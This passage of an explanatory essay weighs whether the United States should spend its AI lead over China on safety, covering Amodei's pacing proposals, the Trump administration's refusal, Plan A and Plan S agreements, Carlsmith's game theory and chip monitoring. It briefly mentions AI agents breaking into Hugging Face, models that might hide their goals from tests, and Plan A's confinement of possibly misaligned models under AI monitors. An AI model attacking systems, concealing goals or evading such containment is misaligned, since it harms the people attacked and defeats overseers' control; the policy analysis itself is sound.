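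However, Amodei feared that agents could be capable of taking over the internet by September 2027 at the latest, while Anthropic's scenario has the longer lead in place in 2028. The danger could therefore come before the lead is lengthened, and the United States would then have to slow down with whatever lead it already has.

It is also unclear whether the government will enforce the controls. In December 2026, Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* described a choice between strict enforcement and a transactional approach that makes the controls part of wider dealings with China. Its analysts thought a middle path more likely. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argued that the country is already far enough ahead to slow down, because its real advantage is having about nine times China's AI compute, not a few months' lead in research. If so, the United States may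 not need to lengthen its lead before slowing down, though it would still need to keep its advantage in chips.

### Five principles for a law

On November 30, Amodei (2026) named five principles for American legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier.

Lifland (2026) quotes most of the details in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they start training a new frontier model or using one internally, and publicly disclose serious incidents. Government agencies, or outside organisations they license, would test the models. Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators. The government could block a model's training, internal use or release if the risk to the public was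 unacceptable, but would have to follow a defined procedure so that officials couldn't make arbitrary decisions in secret.

The speed limit is a waiting period on using new models for AI research. Amodei suggested starting with 60 to 90 days for models with significantly greater capabilities, and letting a qualified agency lengthen the period substantially. He did not object to companies using AI for routine jobs such as writing code to filter data, which they have done for years. He wanted to rule out the extreme case in which a model builds its successor with no human intervention or understanding, and that successor builds the next.

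The 60 to 90 days is much shorter than the nine months the AI Futures Project gave as an example. Eli Lifland, who works there, modeled the effect of the rule if it began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement to a model, which he called a generous assumption. His median estimates were that it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. He stressed that the uncertainty was high. Anthropic's trial of a 14-day wait would have a smaller effect.

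If the present lead is six months and China doesn't slow down, then by Lifland's figures even this fairly mild waiting period would use up a third of the lead by the time AI research is fully automated and more than half by the later milestone. Lifland still wanted a longer wait, and thought that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown.

Lifland reports that Amodei would pace AI development by blocking models that reach certain levels of ability without matching improvements in safety. The AI Futures Project prefers to limit the compute that companies use for AI research.

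*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei also answered the objection that any American rule helps China. He wrote that the United States has other ways to hold China back and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. He asked Congress to pass three bills, known as Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. He no longer makes all safety rules conditional on a much longer lead, but he still thinks a slowdown of a year or more requires one.

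### What a Chinese lead would mean

Amodei's limit makes sense only if a Chinese lead would be very dangerous. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agreed that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but called the danger "more asserted than demonstrated". He asked what China would be leading in, by how much and for how long. One country might have the best model while the other has AI in more factories, and a country with a better model still needs minerals, assembly lines and trained soldiers to build and use drones. He thought a lead mattered only when it changed what one side could do to the other, such as a Chinese system whose cyberattacks the United States could neither detect nor recover from.

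Anthropic's best evidence also comes from cybersecurity. In April 2026 it gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find software flaws and combine them into attacks without human help. Firefox's developers used it to fix more security bugs in one month than they had fixed in all of 2025. Anthropic argued that if a Chinese company had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to get further into critical American infrastructure. A lead of a few months might be enough to do that kind of damage.

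The claim about military domination is weaker because it depends on how quickly armed forces can put AI to use. Anthropic thought a government could field a new AI capability within weeks. ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* compares AI to electricity, which took decades to transform armed forces, mainly through communications, transport and logistics. The article accepts that AI might spread faster, especially if it speeds up its own development. Anthropic warned that China could overcome worse models by adopting them more quickly. By the same reasoning, the United States could make up for a small Chinese lead by adopting AI faster.

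Shultz objected to a different part of the claim. Amodei offered no evidence that Chinese developers are unconcerned about losing control of AI, and Shultz thought it plainly untrue that American companies were "carefully preventing" misalignment. The objection matters because Carlsmith's argument for staying ahead depends on the leader being the more careful developer. Anthropic's figures on safety testing suggest that American companies take more care, but an American company's agents broke into Hugging Face.

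A longer lead could also provoke aggression, though Anthropic expected an overwhelming American advantage to deter it. Bauschard cited a 2025 report by FP Analytics, which warned that if Chinese leaders believed American companies were close to human-level AI, they might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects before the advantage became permanent. He wrote that a large American lead might look to China like "a closing window".

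### Whether a longer lead would go to safety

A longer lead gives a country time but doesn't oblige it to use that time for safety. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, made a version of this objection in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), a reply to the blogger Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*. Alexander wanted careful companies to build powerful AI well before anyone else, work on its safety, and release it at the last possible moment. Buterin found this far more thoughtful than an openly nationalistic call for American dominance, but argued that the two plans are the same in practice because in both, the people who think of themselves as the good side accelerate.

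The objection applies less to export controls, which widen the lead by slowing the follower. But Anthropic also builds frontier models, and the people it is trying to stay ahead of don't see its plan as caution. Stan reports that China's commerce ministry called Amodei's essay proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI". A Chinese technology commentator complained that Amodei accepted the need to cooperate with China while openly trying to widen the American lead.

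Some Chinese researchers feel the same pressure as their American counterparts. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates a blog post by Liu Shengyu of DeepSeek, who expected AI to match him at his own specialty within a year. He kept working on it because he thought other companies would build the same models anyway. He also wrote that he especially didn't want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI. The post went viral, but one post isn't enough to tell how common this view is. If many Chinese developers share it, American efforts to widen the lead may make them work harder to close it.

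### The race to the top

Anthropic's critics say it speeds up the race it wants to slow. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026), a regular critic of technology executives' manifestos, accepted that competition for customers and investors makes AI more dangerous. But he pointed out that Anthropic was winning that competition, preparing to sell shares to the public and telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. He didn't think the industry should regulate itself. Amodei's second essay partly meets this objection, because he asked for a law that would let the government block his own company's models. He also wrote that complying with the law shouldn't protect AI companies from lawsuits, and that states should generally be free to pass stricter rules.

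Amodei's main defence is what he calls the *race to the top*. A company that builds AI carefully can publish its safety methods for others to adopt, and it can push rivals to copy its practices by attracting staff and customers who value them. When someone joins Anthropic because of a particular practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He wrote that after a few recruits have done this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He insisted that the race to the top does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

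He has a recent example. After Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators, Altman said OpenAI would admit them too, and The Patriot Post reports that Musk and Hassabis followed. But the Hugging Face attack had already put every company under pressure to act, so Anthropic's commitment may not have been the only cause.

Amodei admitted that the strategy has a drawback, because it works best for the leading company and being ahead accelerates the whole field. He argued that Anthropic's record justified the strategy overall, and that the company had often given up revenue or a substantial part of its commercial lead for its mission. He also wrote that Anthropic would stop building AI if it concluded that nobody could do so safely.

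Mowshowitz was not persuaded. Amodei had conceded that the race to the top still works, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't in first place, so Anthropic could try to raise standards without leading the race to superintelligence. Mowshowitz thought that Anthropic's safety standards were still far too low and that spreading them didn't justify the extra speed. He agreed that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts the company, but added that at other times it doesn't.

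## The case for keeping full speed

The United States is only months ahead of China, and some people conclude that it shouldn't give up any of that time. President Donald Trump is the most powerful of them. Some opponents of a slowdown think people exaggerate the dangers of AI, so slowing down would gain nothing. Others take the dangers seriously but think falling behind China would be worse.

### The Trump administration's reply

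On September 13, 2026, the day after Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier", reporters at Trump's golf resort in Ireland asked him whether the industry should slow down. He answered that the United States was leading China and he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). He said there could be guardrails but proposed none, and he blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces". He also argued that winning would help deal with the risks.

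The next day Trump posted that the only guardrail AI needed was a "strong and smart" president, and that the government already had tremendous power over AI companies (Chitwood 2026, *Trump Says the Only AI Guardrail Needed*). The government had used some of that power in June, when the White House banned Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models for a couple of weeks because it feared that users could get around their cybersecurity safeguards (Garekar 2026, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*). It had to rely on export control law because the country has no safety law specific to AI. So Trump was willing to stop a particular model that looked dangerous, but not to make companies build the next one more slowly. Even the White House's safety accord with AI companies later in September was voluntary.

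Trump also doubted the companies' motives. In a live phone call to Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, he called the danger "a hoax" and asked when an industry's leaders had ever called for rules that could bankrupt them. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, suspected that the companies wanted rules to hold back newer rivals and feared lawsuits if their models enabled a damaging cyberattack. An opinion piece in The Daily Wire had made a similar charge against Anthropic in May. Trump's argument conflicts with Sacks's, because rules that could bankrupt the leading companies would hardly protect them.

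Sacks made the better point that a company frightened by its own unreleased models can slow down without anyone's permission. But if it did, an American rival would soon overtake it.

Other officials were more measured. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, accepted the need for some safety measures, but said two days after Trump's remarks that the United States would lose its edge under a moratorium, according to Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to hold AI companies accountable for what they build while staying ahead of China. In May he had given another reason to protect the lead, saying that the two countries could set up a protocol for AI safety only because the United States was ahead, according to Axios' *The 3 big conflicts in AI race against China* (2026).

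Few others shared the administration's position. In late September, *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasted Trump's call to leave AI "exactly where it is" even with the position of China's leader, Xi Jinping. *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026) pointed out that the companies that had asked for a slowdown build most of the models with which the United States is racing China.

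### The stakes of coming second

The administration had already applied similar reasoning to the armed forces. In a January memo, the Department of War (2026) told commanders that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The department wanted troops to have the latest models within 30 days of public release, and it planned a board that could waive any internal requirement Congress had not written into law. If a slowdown delayed new models, American troops would wait longer for upgrades while China's might not.

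However, the memo is about how fast the armed forces adopt AI and doesn't discuss how fast companies should build better models. An army that takes a year to start using a new model loses more from that delay than from a two-month slowdown at the companies.

Politicians from both parties fear much wider losses. Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, warned that if the United States falls behind on AI it will fall behind "economically, militarily, scientifically, educationally", as quoted in a Lawfare article that rejects the idea of a race that must be won at all costs. The Republican senator Ted Cruz expected the winner's values to dominate AI, and Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025) reported that he put beating China ahead of regulating AI safety. At a House hearing in June 2025, the Democrat Raja Krishnamoorthi warned that China was pushing all-out to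 dominate AGI (U.S. Congress, 2025). He illustrated the danger with a clip from *The Matrix*, a film about AI escaping human control, which could happen whichever country builds the AI.

These warnings apply better to a large Chinese lead than to a small one. Axios' *Trump's America-First AI risk* (2025) predicted that American economic and military dominance would evaporate if China gained a "decisive advantage". China is several months behind the US today, and its own power hasn't evaporated. The case for full speed therefore depends on a short Chinese lead turning into a long one.

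### Whether a lost lead can be regained

A country that falls behind has to move faster than its rival to get back in front. Suppose the United States slowed down too much and ended up three months behind China. To be six months ahead again a year later, it would need to make 21 months of progress while China made 12, or move 1.75 times as fast. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain regains the lead only with its American rivals' compute.

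Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, argued that a country can win the AI race by producing the open-weight model that everyone else builds on or by reaching superintelligence first, and that Amodei's plan threatens both routes. China is already ahead on open-weight models. Users downloaded Qwen, a Chinese family of models, three billion times in six months, and Leavy thought its spread in developing countries was giving China huge leverage. Countries that have built their systems on Chinese models may find it expensive to switch. Amodei wants developers to be able to withdraw a dangerous model, which is impossible with open-weight models because anyone can keep a copy.

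But the United States leads only in closed models, so it has no open-weight lead to give up. Developing closed models at full speed won't by itself win over users who want a model they can download.

Superintelligence is the more serious case. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 for a "sprint to superintelligence" to get there before China, and The News International's *Is AI race with China makes safety second priority?* (2026) notes that a US-China economic commission repeated the point in a report to Congress. If the first country to build superintelligence could use it to stay ahead permanently, losing the race by a month would be as bad as losing it by a year.

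### Checking on a rival

The AI Futures Project says the government could address the risk of slowing too much by lifting its limits when China was about to take the lead. That requires the government to know how close China is. In May 2026 a Commerce Department analysis put DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model, about eight months behind the American frontier. In June Sacks estimated the lead at six to nine months, according to *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China* (Moriarty, 2026). By October Jake Sullivan, who was President Biden's national security adviser, put it at about six months, according to *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (The Harvard Crimson, 2026). The lead may have shrunk, or the estimates may differ. Either way, a government that relied on the higher figures could slow down for too long.

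Sullivan warned that the push to stay ahead shouldn't come at the expense of safety, and he didn't conclude that the United States should run at full speed.

Checking whether China has slowed down is harder still. IFP recommended that the United States use its AI talks with China to prepare ways of verifying limits on AI development, so the means of checking still have to be built. Some influential people in China also reject a slowdown. Gao Wen, who sits on a national advisory committee on AI, told a Hong Kong forum on December 2 that "development is paramount" (Faisal, 2026, *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*).

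This objection is much stronger against an agreement than against spending a lead. A leader that slows down alone already assumes that the follower will continue at full speed, so it has no promise to verify. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposed a middle option in which one company would pause, then resume training if its pause didn't lead others to pause. He acknowledged that the company would have to act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals were doing, which companies tend not to do.

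### How a small lead grows

People who expect recursive self-improvement have a further reason to keep every month of the lead. Suppose AI models become good enough to make research five times faster. If the leader gets such models three months before the follower, it makes what would have been 15 months of progress at the old pace before the follower gets them. The table measures progress in months at the old pace.

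| Months since the leader reached the threshold | Leader's progress past it | Follower's progress past it | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −3 | 3 |
| 1 | 5 | −2 | 7 |
| 2 | 10 | −1 | 11 |
| 3 | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| 4 | 20 | 5 | 15 |

A 3-month lead has become a gap of 15 months of progress. That is almost four times the gap that Epoch AI measured between open and closed models. A leader that far ahead might be able to find and exploit software flaws that the follower couldn't detect.

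The lead hasn't grown in calendar time, though. Once the follower also moves five times faster, it can cover those 15 months of progress in three months, so it is as far behind as it was at the start. The lead grows in calendar time only if the follower gets a smaller boost, perhaps because it has fewer chips. At three times the old pace, the follower would need five months to cover the gap, and it would fall further behind every month.

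Slowing down at this stage uses up the lead quickly. If the leader kept to its old pace instead of speeding up for the three months after it reached the threshold, it would be ahead by only three months of progress at that pace when the follower got there. The follower could then cover that distance in about 18 days, so the leader would have used up 80% of its lead.

The fivefold figure is only an example, and the result depends heavily on it. Fist, Khan and colleagues concluded in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that there is empirical support for rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but were less sure how much this automation would speed up AI. If the speedup is small, or if the follower can quickly copy what the leader discovers, a three-month lead stays close to three months of progress.

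The same speed also leaves less time for safety. If a company takes three months to find and repair a fault, AI advances in that time by what used to take 15 months. A new generation of models that used to take six months would arrive in about five weeks, so by the time the company finished its repair, the repaired model could be two generations old. Anyone who wants to run at full speed through this period therefore has to assume that AI will speed up safety research about as much as everything else, or that the danger is small enough to accept. Otherwise, a company most needs to slow down just when its lead is worth most.

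### What safety rules cost

Scott Alexander argued in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (2025) that many safety rules would barely slow American companies. He looked at California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Dean Ball's proposed federal bill. These bills focused on making the biggest companies disclose their safety policies and the rules their models are meant to follow, and on protecting whistleblowers. Companies would also test whether their models could help cause mass casualties, and report dangerous results to the government.

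Alexander estimated that METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that run similar tests, spend about $5 million and $15 million a year. He allowed $25 million for a large company to do the same work. He expected OpenAI to spend between $25 billion and $75 billion on training GPT-6, so testing would add at most 0.1% to the cost. People who worked at AI companies told him that complexity, staff and delay would bring the true figure closer to 1%. He added perhaps another 1% for outside audits and tracking the location of chips, the demands he expected next.

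Alexander put the American advantage in compute over China at tenfold and equated that with a lead of one to two years. If safety rules make each training run 2% more expensive, a company that could have trained a model 10 times as large as China's best can still train one about 9.8 times as large. If each doubling of compute adds the same amount of time to the lead, the 2% increase shortens it by three to six days.

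Some rules might lengthen the lead. SB 53 makes companies report how they protect unreleased models from theft, and tracking chips would make smuggling harder. Alexander thought that selling advanced chips to China would do far more damage than safety rules, since it could cut the American advantage to about twofold. He complained that some of the loudest opponents of those rules, including Sacks, supported the sales. He accepted that other kinds of regulation could hurt, such as a Colorado law that makes schools, hospitals and businesses assess every year whether the AI they use in decisions discriminates against people.

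Alexander's estimate covers testing and disclosure, and is little help in judging a deliberate slowdown. He noted that most people who discuss a pause want a mutual one. He also conceded that the race with China would become a relevant objection if governments adopted rules strong enough to slow American AI substantially, perhaps at about the time China solved its chip shortage. Of the five principles in Amodei's second essay, Alexander's figures fit risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators, but not a waiting period, which Lifland estimates would use up months of the lead rather than days.

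They fit a limit on compute even less well. If American companies cut AI research and development from half their compute to Kokotajlo's 10%, while Chinese companies stayed at half, a tenfold American advantage in research compute would shrink to twofold.

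## The case that only an agreement buys enough time

Amodei wants to slow down within the limits of the American lead, and Trump doesn't want to give up any of it. Others think the lead is too short to matter much, because nobody will learn to make superintelligence safe in a few months or even a couple of years. They also expect China to keep going if the United States stops alone, so they want the two countries to slow down together.

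Lifland made this argument on December 1, 2026, the day after Amodei published his second essay. He understood Amodei to believe that American rules could probably make the risks very small without an international deal. Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project think reducing the risks that far would take many years of slowdown, and that the American lead is "nowhere near that long". They don't expect developers to know within a year or two how to align superintelligence with high confidence, even if AI models speed up the research.

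Kokotajlo explained why in a July interview with Rodriguez and Cox (2026). Like Soares, he expects developers to have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence, sometimes to restart training with a different design. He also doubts that tests would reveal a model that was hiding its goals. He thinks even a decade would probably be too short if only humans did the research, but he finds it plausible that a billion trustworthy AI models working at 100 times human speed could solve the problem in a few years. Much of the decade would therefore go towards getting models that people could trust with the work.

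These are judgements about an unsolved problem, and Kokotajlo said he was unsure how long solving it would take. If alignment turns out to be much easier, the case for a deal is weaker.

### Pause first, then negotiate

Lifland would have the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a slowdown. Spending the lead on a slow, careful approach to superintelligence is his fallback if the talks fail and China's leaders seem determined to race regardless. American companies would then resume work as slowly as they could without losing to China, while the government tried to slow China down, as in Plan B.

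But the opening pause also uses up the lead. In *AI 2040*'s Plan C story, the President negotiates for a year before the talks fail. If the US started six months ahead and China kept its present speed, a pause of that length would leave the US six months behind.

China might not keep an agreement. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that slowing the United States slows China too, because Chinese progress largely builds on American progress. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, found a similar effect in a mathematical model. As a follower catches up, it has less to learn from the leader, so a leader that pauses stays ahead for longer than its lead in months suggests. How much longer is uncertain, so Lifland's plan depends on American officials knowing when to stop negotiating.

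### Plan A

The AI Futures Project set out the deal it wants in *AI 2040*. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. The deal delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

Kokotajlo described four principles behind the plan:

- **Buy time.** AI keeps improving every year, but governments prevent the sudden acceleration that would come from AI models automating AI research.
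- **Publish the research.** Companies disclose how they train their models and what they do on their research computers, while customers' conversations stay private. Outsiders can then spot dangerous methods and check what values a company is giving its models.
- **Let others catch up.** Dozens of companies around the world reach the frontier, so no company or government has the only powerful AI.
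- **Make the progress reversible.** If the deal collapses, the datacentres that countries built under it get destroyed, so that nobody can race with the extra computing power.

Each country would regulate its own companies, without a world regulator, and the other countries would be able to check what those companies were doing.

Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, describes how the decade unfolds in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). In the early 2030s, companies train better models under a capability ceiling that the two countries raise together. In the mid-2030s, they pause at about the level of the best human experts, then set huge numbers of these models to work on alignment.

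The models might still be misaligned, so the plan relies at first on confining them. They run in datacentres with such slow outside connections that copying a model out would take decades. AI models from other companies and countries watch them and report anything suspicious to people. The authors don't think this would contain a superintelligence, so the pause comes before one exists. If alignment is still unsolved in 2040, the pause can continue.

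Alexander also explained why the authors didn't want to go slower. Arms control agreements tend to collapse. The nuclear treaties between the United States and Russia lasted a few decades, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. Chips and algorithms also keep improving, so a dangerous model might eventually need only the kind of computers a university owns. At that point nobody could be sure that a rival wasn't hiding enough of them.

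### Plan S

Plan S is a halt with no end date. Lifland uses the name for the draft agreement in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2025). They thought a pause by the United States alone might gain about six months, and a joint pause with China might gain a couple of years before another country caught up. They therefore wanted the two countries to lead a coalition that would make the halt worldwide.

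The draft limits training by the number of FLOP, the arithmetic operations used to train a model. Nobody could train a model using more than 10^24 FLOP. Between 10^22 and 10^24, developers would need approval and monitoring, and below that they could train without restriction. The ceiling is lower than the present frontier, since DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, used about four times as much. People could keep using existing models.

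A limit on compute alone would gradually stop working, because the compute needed to train a model of a given ability has been falling by about two-thirds a year. After four years at that rate, 16 chips could do training that takes about 1,300 today. A single discovery can also speed this up. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed about sevenfold, roughly two years of ordinary progress. Scher and colleagues would therefore ban research that makes general AI more capable, with exceptions for narrow uses such as self-driving cars.

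| | Plan A | Plan S |
|---|---|---|
| Length | About a decade, longer if alignment is unsolved | As long as necessary, possibly decades |
| Frontier models | Improve under a shared ceiling | Stop improving |
| AI research | Companies publish it | Governments ban the work that leads towards superintelligence |
| Who does the safety work | Mostly AI models at the level of human experts | Mostly people, since more capable models would be too dangerous to build |
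| Conditions for going further | Strong evidence that the models are aligned | A long record of solving alignment problems, expert consensus, and controls on misuse |

The plans differ most on whether to build human-level AI to study alignment. Scher and colleagues doubted that early human-level models could solve alignment, or that people could be confident of controlling them. More capable models might do better but would be more dangerous to build. The AI Futures Project accepts some of that danger because it doesn't expect a halt to last for decades.

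### Carlsmith's two-country game

Any deal has to survive each side's temptation to break it. In Carlsmith's example, the risk of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first and 60% if your rival does. He also supposed that if neither country rushes, the risk falls to 10%, and neither dominates the other if humanity survives.

Carlsmith didn't put numbers on how much a country would value each outcome. As an illustration, suppose extinction is worth 0 to your country, a world it leads is worth 1, a world the rival leads is worth 0.5, and a shared world is worth 0.75. Multiplying the value of each outcome by the chance of survival gives the value of each choice to your country. This illustration assumes that if both countries rush, each is equally likely to finish first.

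| | Rival goes slow | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **You go slow** | 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675 | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 |
| **You rush** | 0.5 × 1 = 0.50 | average of 0.50 and 0.20 = 0.35 |

You do better by rushing if the rival rushes and by going slow if it goes slow. When the rival goes slow, leading the world isn't worth to you the 40 percentage points of extinction risk that rushing would add. If the rival sees the situation the same way, neither country has a reason to speed up once both are going slow.

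Carlsmith therefore compared AI to a stag hunt instead of a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by defecting whatever the other does. In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, but either can catch a hare alone. Each should hunt the stag if the other will. So a country that assumes its rival will race may cause the race by preparing for it.

The result depends on what each country believes:

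- **How dangerous rushing is.** With the other numbers unchanged, a country that puts the risk of rushing alone below 32.5% does better by rushing. Carlsmith noted that someone who thinks alignment risks aren't real might rush whatever the rival did, and might not even want a deal that slowed both sides. Trump, who has called the danger a hoax, may be in this position.
- **How bad it would be if the rival led.** If your country thinks that would be as bad as extinction, a shared world is worth only 0.5 by the same averaging. Going slow together is then worth 0.45, less than the 0.5 from rushing. Going slow is better only if a world led by the rival is worth more than about a ninth of a world led by your country.
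- **How much safety the time buys.** If going slow together only cuts the risk to 40%, it is worth 0.45, and each country does better by breaking the deal. A short deal that achieves little is therefore harder to keep than a long one that works.
- **Whether the rival will keep its word.** With the values in the table, your country should go slow if it thinks there is at least a 46% chance that the rival will too. If a world led by the rival is worth only 0.25, the figure rises to 76%. Countries that fear each other more need better ways to check on each other.

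Carlsmith pointed out that a second country's rush might add to the danger. If a country believes this, going slow could be its better choice even against a rival that rushes. Suppose the two countries' alignment efforts succeed or fail independently, and a failure by either one kills everyone. If both rush, the chance of survival is 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%, and rushing is worth 0.15. Going slow while the rival rushes is worth 0.20.

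Carlsmith argued only that people shouldn't assume the incentives are as bad as in a prisoner's dilemma, not that countries would slow down without enforcement.

### Catching a cheat

Both plans rely on counting chips, which are easier to find than algorithms. Only a few companies design advanced AI chips and only a few factories make them, so inspectors could follow every new one to a licensed buyer. Alexander reported that the AI Futures Project expects governments to find 98.5% of existing chips as well, since most are in very large datacentres and sales records would help them find many of the rest. The two countries would then move the chips to licensed sites that the other could inspect. He thought the monitoring equipment would take one to two years to develop. According to Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo expects the equipment to add 0.1 to 1% to the cost of a new datacentre.

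Scher and colleagues would forbid anyone to keep chips equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. Inspectors would have continuous physical access until engineers developed tamper-resistant controls on the chips themselves. To enforce the research ban, governments would use intelligence agencies, interviews and whistleblowers. Probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research, which would make the ban easier to enforce. Countries that broke the rules would face sanctions first and, if necessary, action to disrupt their projects.

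Inspectors would still miss some chips. The AI Futures Project calculated that a country using a hidden 1.5% of its chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Carlsmith cited a less reassuring estimate, that the compute needed for a given level of performance has halved about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with 1% of the leader's compute would match a paused frontier in about four and a half years. However, he expected algorithms to improve more slowly during a pause. Plan A also keeps raising the legal frontier, so a secret project would have further to go to overtake it, though the project could use the research that Plan A makes public.

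In Gan's model, a secret project reaches the frozen frontier sooner as the world's compute grows, so the other side has less time to respond. A pause holds only as long as the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains by cooperating. In one example, that condition holds for 18.9 months. If both sides also do matching safety research that each can verify, it holds for 25.5 months, and halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, still under three years. The example assumes a fixed amount of warning time, so these figures don't predict how long a real deal would last. But they show why Plan A aims to limit what extra compute could do if the deal broke down.

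Technical work also answers only part of the question. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares ways of tracking chips and inspecting datacentres, but leaves out legal and commercial obstacles and objections about sovereignty. In the Plan C story, the deal fails over a sovereignty objection to Chinese inspections.

### Whether the two governments would sign

Critics doubt that politicians would accept these terms. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman argued that Plan A attracts China by giving it access to American algorithms, time for its companies to catch up and a place near the frontier. These are the concessions Washington would be most likely to reject. But a deal that kept a decisive American lead would look to Beijing like an attempt to contain China.

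A reader of the AI Futures Project's launch post objected that the scenario assumes American leaders will see AI and China as parts of the same problem by 2028, a view most politicians don't hold. The reader also thought that a government convinced of the danger would probably take over the AI companies.

The authors concede part of this. Alexander wrote that the American president in the plot is wise by design, and that only the other countries have to behave realistically. He thought China might plausibly agree because it is behind and would gain from an enforced tie. This helps answer Friedman's objection about China but strengthens it about the United States.

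Kokotajlo's best answer for Americans is that superintelligence could also threaten their own democracy. A president could use it to become a dictator, which would be hard to do with nuclear weapons, so Americans have a reason to want a deal even if it means giving up their lead. He also pointed to the Second World War, when the United States and the Soviet Union planned the war together while spying on each other. But a common enemy was already attacking them, and many politicians don't yet believe that superintelligence is a common threat.

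Scher and colleagues admitted that no government was ready for their agreement and proposed building up to it in stages, starting with measures to increase transparency and confidence. Carlsmith thought people dismissed this kind of cooperation too quickly, because political will could change a great deal once AI started to transform people's lives.

In July, *AI 2040* put the chance of Plan A or something like it at 5 to 20%, about the same as its estimate for burning the lead under Plan C. Lawfare reports that Kokotajlo has already changed his estimate. So even Plan A's supporters think it probably won't happen. They favour it because they think the alternatives are worse, although Kokotajlo gave it roughly a 15% chance of ending in total catastrophe.

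### What an agreement could cost

Carlsmith supports serious efforts to restrain AI, but he warned that an international deal could do harm, mainly by concentrating power. A national regulator can approve aircraft without building any, but rival countries have no neutral body they would trust to approve each other's AI. They might instead merge their projects, or let one country enforce the rules by military dominance. Looking for secret research on algorithms could also require frightening levels of surveillance.

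Scher and colleagues replied that the current race concentrates power more than an agreement would, because perhaps one to ten people would control the first superintelligence. They would limit abuse by keeping the authorities' powers narrow, sharing control among countries and making the rules transparent. Plan A avoids a single project by spreading powerful AI among many companies. It also needs less surveillance than Plan S because it doesn't ban research, though a secret project could more easily learn from everyone else.

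A deal could also give authoritarian countries time to catch up. Inspectors might have to see how a more capable model worked before companies could build it, and a country would expect foreign inspectors to pass its secrets home. Carlsmith thought advocates of a slowdown had been too unwilling to admit this drawback. Scher and colleagues admitted that their agreement gives up the American lead. Plan A makes catching up a goal, on the view that several roughly equal powers are safer than one with a monopoly. People who think a Chinese-led world would be almost as bad as extinction are unlikely to accept that, as the game suggests.

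Carlsmith briefly mentioned the danger that stored-up progress could be released suddenly. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that if a deal broke down, countries might resume the race with 10 or even 100 times as much compute as when they stopped. In response, Plan A proposes destroying the new datacentres, though the published research would remain. Scher and colleagues considered dismantling existing chips and the factories that make them, after which a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided against it so that people could keep using today's AI, and relied on inspections and enforcement instead.

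Delay does harm even if the deal works. People keep dying of diseases that advanced AI might cure, and the world stays exposed to nuclear war and engineered pandemics. Carlsmith used a rough figure of 0.1% a year for the risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI. He calculated that waiting would be worthwhile if each year cut the risk from misaligned AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He thought this would be easy for several years but perhaps not for decades. That supports a long pause but counts against keeping Plan S in force until experts are nearly certain.

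Carlsmith expected that a large coalition could hold back the most dangerous AI for at least a few years, and thought those years would be the most valuable for alignment research. A few years would be several times longer than the present American lead, but less than the decade in Plan A.

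## How far ahead the United States is

The main estimates of the American lead in AI models for 2026 range from about four to nine months, and much of the disagreement comes from how people measure it. The United States also has several times as much compute as China. If compute matters more than the lead in models, the country could slow down for longer than these estimates suggest.

### Estimates in months

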